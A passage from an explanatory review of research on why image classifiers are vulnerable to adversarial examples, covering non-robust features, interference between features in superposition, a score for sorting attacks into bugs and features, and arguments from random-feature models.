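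Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that non-robust features predict the label, and the experiment does not refute this. In the non-robust dataset, a picture that looks like a cat may have the label "deer" and a faint pattern that typical deer images share. Training without labels does little to make an encoder preserve that pattern, because the visible cat explains nearly all of the image. If the pattern is lost, the linear classifier cannot use it to predict the label. The low ratios do show that networks need labels to pick out these patterns, which makes the patterns a poor candidate for a general description of images.

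Li and colleagues also found that attacks transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between learning methods, even when both networks were ResNet-50s. The bug explanation can't account for the good transfer between architectures, and the poor transfer between methods is equally hard to reconcile with the claim that the data alone determine the vulnerability.

Training on the "robust" images of Ilyas and colleagues gives further evidence against that claim. Engstrom and colleagues had used those images to argue that no part of ordinary training makes a network vulnerable on every dataset. But when Li and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on similar images of their own, it kept only about 12% accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Changing the data reduced the vulnerability to small attacks but did not remove it.

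*Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) studies small networks that learn to recognise a single class and reject everything else. It reports that their non-robust features do not necessarily correlate with the content that matters for the task, and concludes that networks sometimes learn features that are neither useful nor robust.

### Interference between crowded features

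A network layer with m dimensions can represent more than m features by giving each one a direction and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If feature i has activation aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length one, the layer's state is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ, and reading out feature j gives

aⱼ + (the sum of aᵢ·(vⱼ·vᵢ) over all other features i).

The interference is the sum of the features' contributions. It stays small on natural inputs because only a few features are active at once. An attacker can slightly change many features at once so that their small contributions add up.

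If n directions spread evenly over m dimensions, the squared overlaps of one direction with all n, itself included, add up to n/m. An attack that changes the activations by a total length of ε can therefore shift a readout by up to

ε·√(n/m),

where perpendicular features would allow only ε. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, superposition makes the attack 2.2 times as strong. A tenfold gain at a single layer would take 100 features per dimension, though interference can also build up over several layers.

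*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported that a small network's vulnerability to adversarial examples rises with the number of features per dimension, but was hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks this explains. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition may be the main cause. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Making the features sparser, so that fewer are active at once, increases superposition. Across 30 networks with different sparsity, vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where networks store pairs of features as opposite directions.

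They then intervened on robustness and found that adversarial training reduced superposition at a given sparsity. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one. But the robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so that level can't be the only factor.

The evidence from real networks is more indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18s that had received different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations from a few active features, and Gorton and Lewis expect it to do worse when there is more superposition. Reconstruction errors were lower for the more robust networks. Reduced superposition was the only explanation Gorton and Lewis could think of, but the errors could also be lower because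 a robust network's activations vary mainly in a few directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however the network arranges its features. This is plausible because Tsilivis and Kempe found that adversarial training concentrates a network's kernel in its largest eigenvalues.

They also found that projected gradient descent raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, while the one-step attack raised it only to 128. The larger increase is consistent with an attack that slightly changes many features at once, but other kinds of unusual inputs might also activate extra features.

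Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task with a known correct answer for every possible input. The input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network must compress this evidence through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than there are classes. They recomputed the correct class after each attack and counted only attacks that changed the prediction but not the correct class.

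If W holds the weights into the bottleneck and w_s and w_t are the output weights of the original and target classes, the best ℓ2 perturbation points along

Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

Gradient attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction. This agreement is weak evidence, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two linear scores with or without superposition. Removing the compression was a better test. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Adding classes while keeping the bottleneck fixed steadily lowered robust accuracy.

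The input x does not appear in the formula, so the best direction for a given pair of classes is the same for every input. Whether it also works on another network depends on how the two networks arrange their features. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. After Stevinson and colleagues made neighbouring classes tend to be active together, the networks arranged the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. So in this experiment the bottleneck creates the vulnerability, but the data determine whether attacks transfer.

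They also trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a bottleneck before the output. They used the overlaps between output weights to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. Part of the high correlation is almost automatic, because an attack in two dimensions has few other ways to move towards the target. The two-dimensional network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy against 89.3%. Without a bottleneck, stronger weight decay also raised the correlation, from 0.14 to 0.79, as the activations came to occupy fewer dimensions.

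These correlations describe the pattern of an attack but not how large it has to be. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

### Sorting individual attacks

Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to tell which adversarial examples use features of the data. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and average their predictions. They then measure how far the attack moves this average and divide by the typical distance between clean images of the original and target classes. A score near 1 means the other networks' predictions shift about as much as they would if the image had changed class. A score near 0 means their predictions barely change, which marks the example as a bug.

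The table shows the share of successful ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network so that small changes to its weights do not raise the loss much.

| Training | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% | – | – |
| Sharpness-aware | 27.8% | 16.2% | 3.8% | 0.2% | – | – |
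| Adversarial | – | – | 42.8% | 36.6% | 24.5% | 3.5% |

At the smallest budget, most of the successful attacks on an ordinary network are bugs, but at the common budget of 8/255 almost none are. Nakkiran's perturbations show that bugs still exist at 8/255, but an ordinary gradient attack rarely finds one. The exact shares depend on the cutoff. In Nakkiran's experiment, nearly half of the standard attacks at 8/255 failed to make a new network predict the target class, though many of them may still have moved its output by more than a tenth of the usual distance.

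Bugs are also more fragile than other adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to attacked images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95% of the time, while those made by Nakkiran's method kept it 4% of the time and went back to their correct label 86% of the time.

Sharpness-aware training reduced the share of bugs but did not make the useful features more robust. Attacks needed perturbations with an average ℓ2 norm of 0.38 to alter the features of the data, the same as for an ordinary network, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. Bugs and non-robust useful features therefore seem to be at least partly separate weaknesses, and a defence can address one without the other.

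The score has a serious limitation because it measures whatever networks trained on the same data have in common, including accidents of the training sample. Suppose two random-feature models have different random weights but train on the same inputs, with labels chosen by coin flips. With many features and relatively few training points, both models have nearly the same linear component, the sum of the training inputs signed by their labels. An attack on one model therefore works on the other and would get a high score, although the data contain nothing to learn. Training the extra networks on separate samples would remove this problem.

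Interference between features can also produce high scores. Attacks transferred between Stevinson and colleagues' networks when the networks arranged their features similarly, so the score would not have classified these attacks as bugs. The score therefore cannot distinguish the superposition explanation from the one based on predictive patterns.

### The argument from random features

Random-feature models suggest a short argument about what vulnerability requires:

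1. The hidden weights are random, so the hidden features encode nothing about the data.
2. The trained model is still fragile.
3. Therefore, fragility does not require learned hidden features.

The first premise is true, but the argument can't show that the data are irrelevant. Training still fits the readout θ, and an attacker exploits the whole model. In a wide model with few training points, the shared direction β comes almost entirely from the training inputs and their labels.

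The second premise holds only under certain conditions. The theorem of Bombari and colleagues, for instance, requires an exact fit to noisy labels and an activation with a nonzero average slope. But it also covers labels that are pure noise, where the model is sensitive even though there is no predictive pattern to exploit. Fitting noise is therefore enough by itself to make the model sensitive, as it was with Nakkiran's black and white images.

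One model that is vulnerable to adversarial examples without learned hidden features is enough to show that the vulnerability doesn't require them. Linear classifiers, which have no hidden layer, were already a known example. Random-feature models extend the result to nonlinear models flexible enough to fit every training label.

Montanari and Wu proved that untrained networks are fragile, so fragility does not require training data. But perturbing an untrained network's input does not turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, and training may remove this kind of fragility or replace it with another.

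Random features also bear on superposition. When a model has many more hidden units than inputs, its random weights spread the input coordinates over more than enough dimensions, in nearly perpendicular directions. The model can still be fragile, so crowding the inputs into too few dimensions is not necessary. (One could instead count every hidden unit as a feature and say that the input space is crowded, but that would not apply to a linear classifier.)

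None of this shows which mechanism matters most in a deep network. A cause can be unnecessary in general and still account for most of the vulnerability in a particular kind of model. Tsilivis and Kempe's test with frozen kernels suggests that the hidden features a deep network learns affect its robustness. To compare the mechanisms, researchers would have to change one of them in a deep network while holding the others fixed. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to do this for superposition in real networks, and a random-feature model cannot replace this experiment because its hidden features never change.
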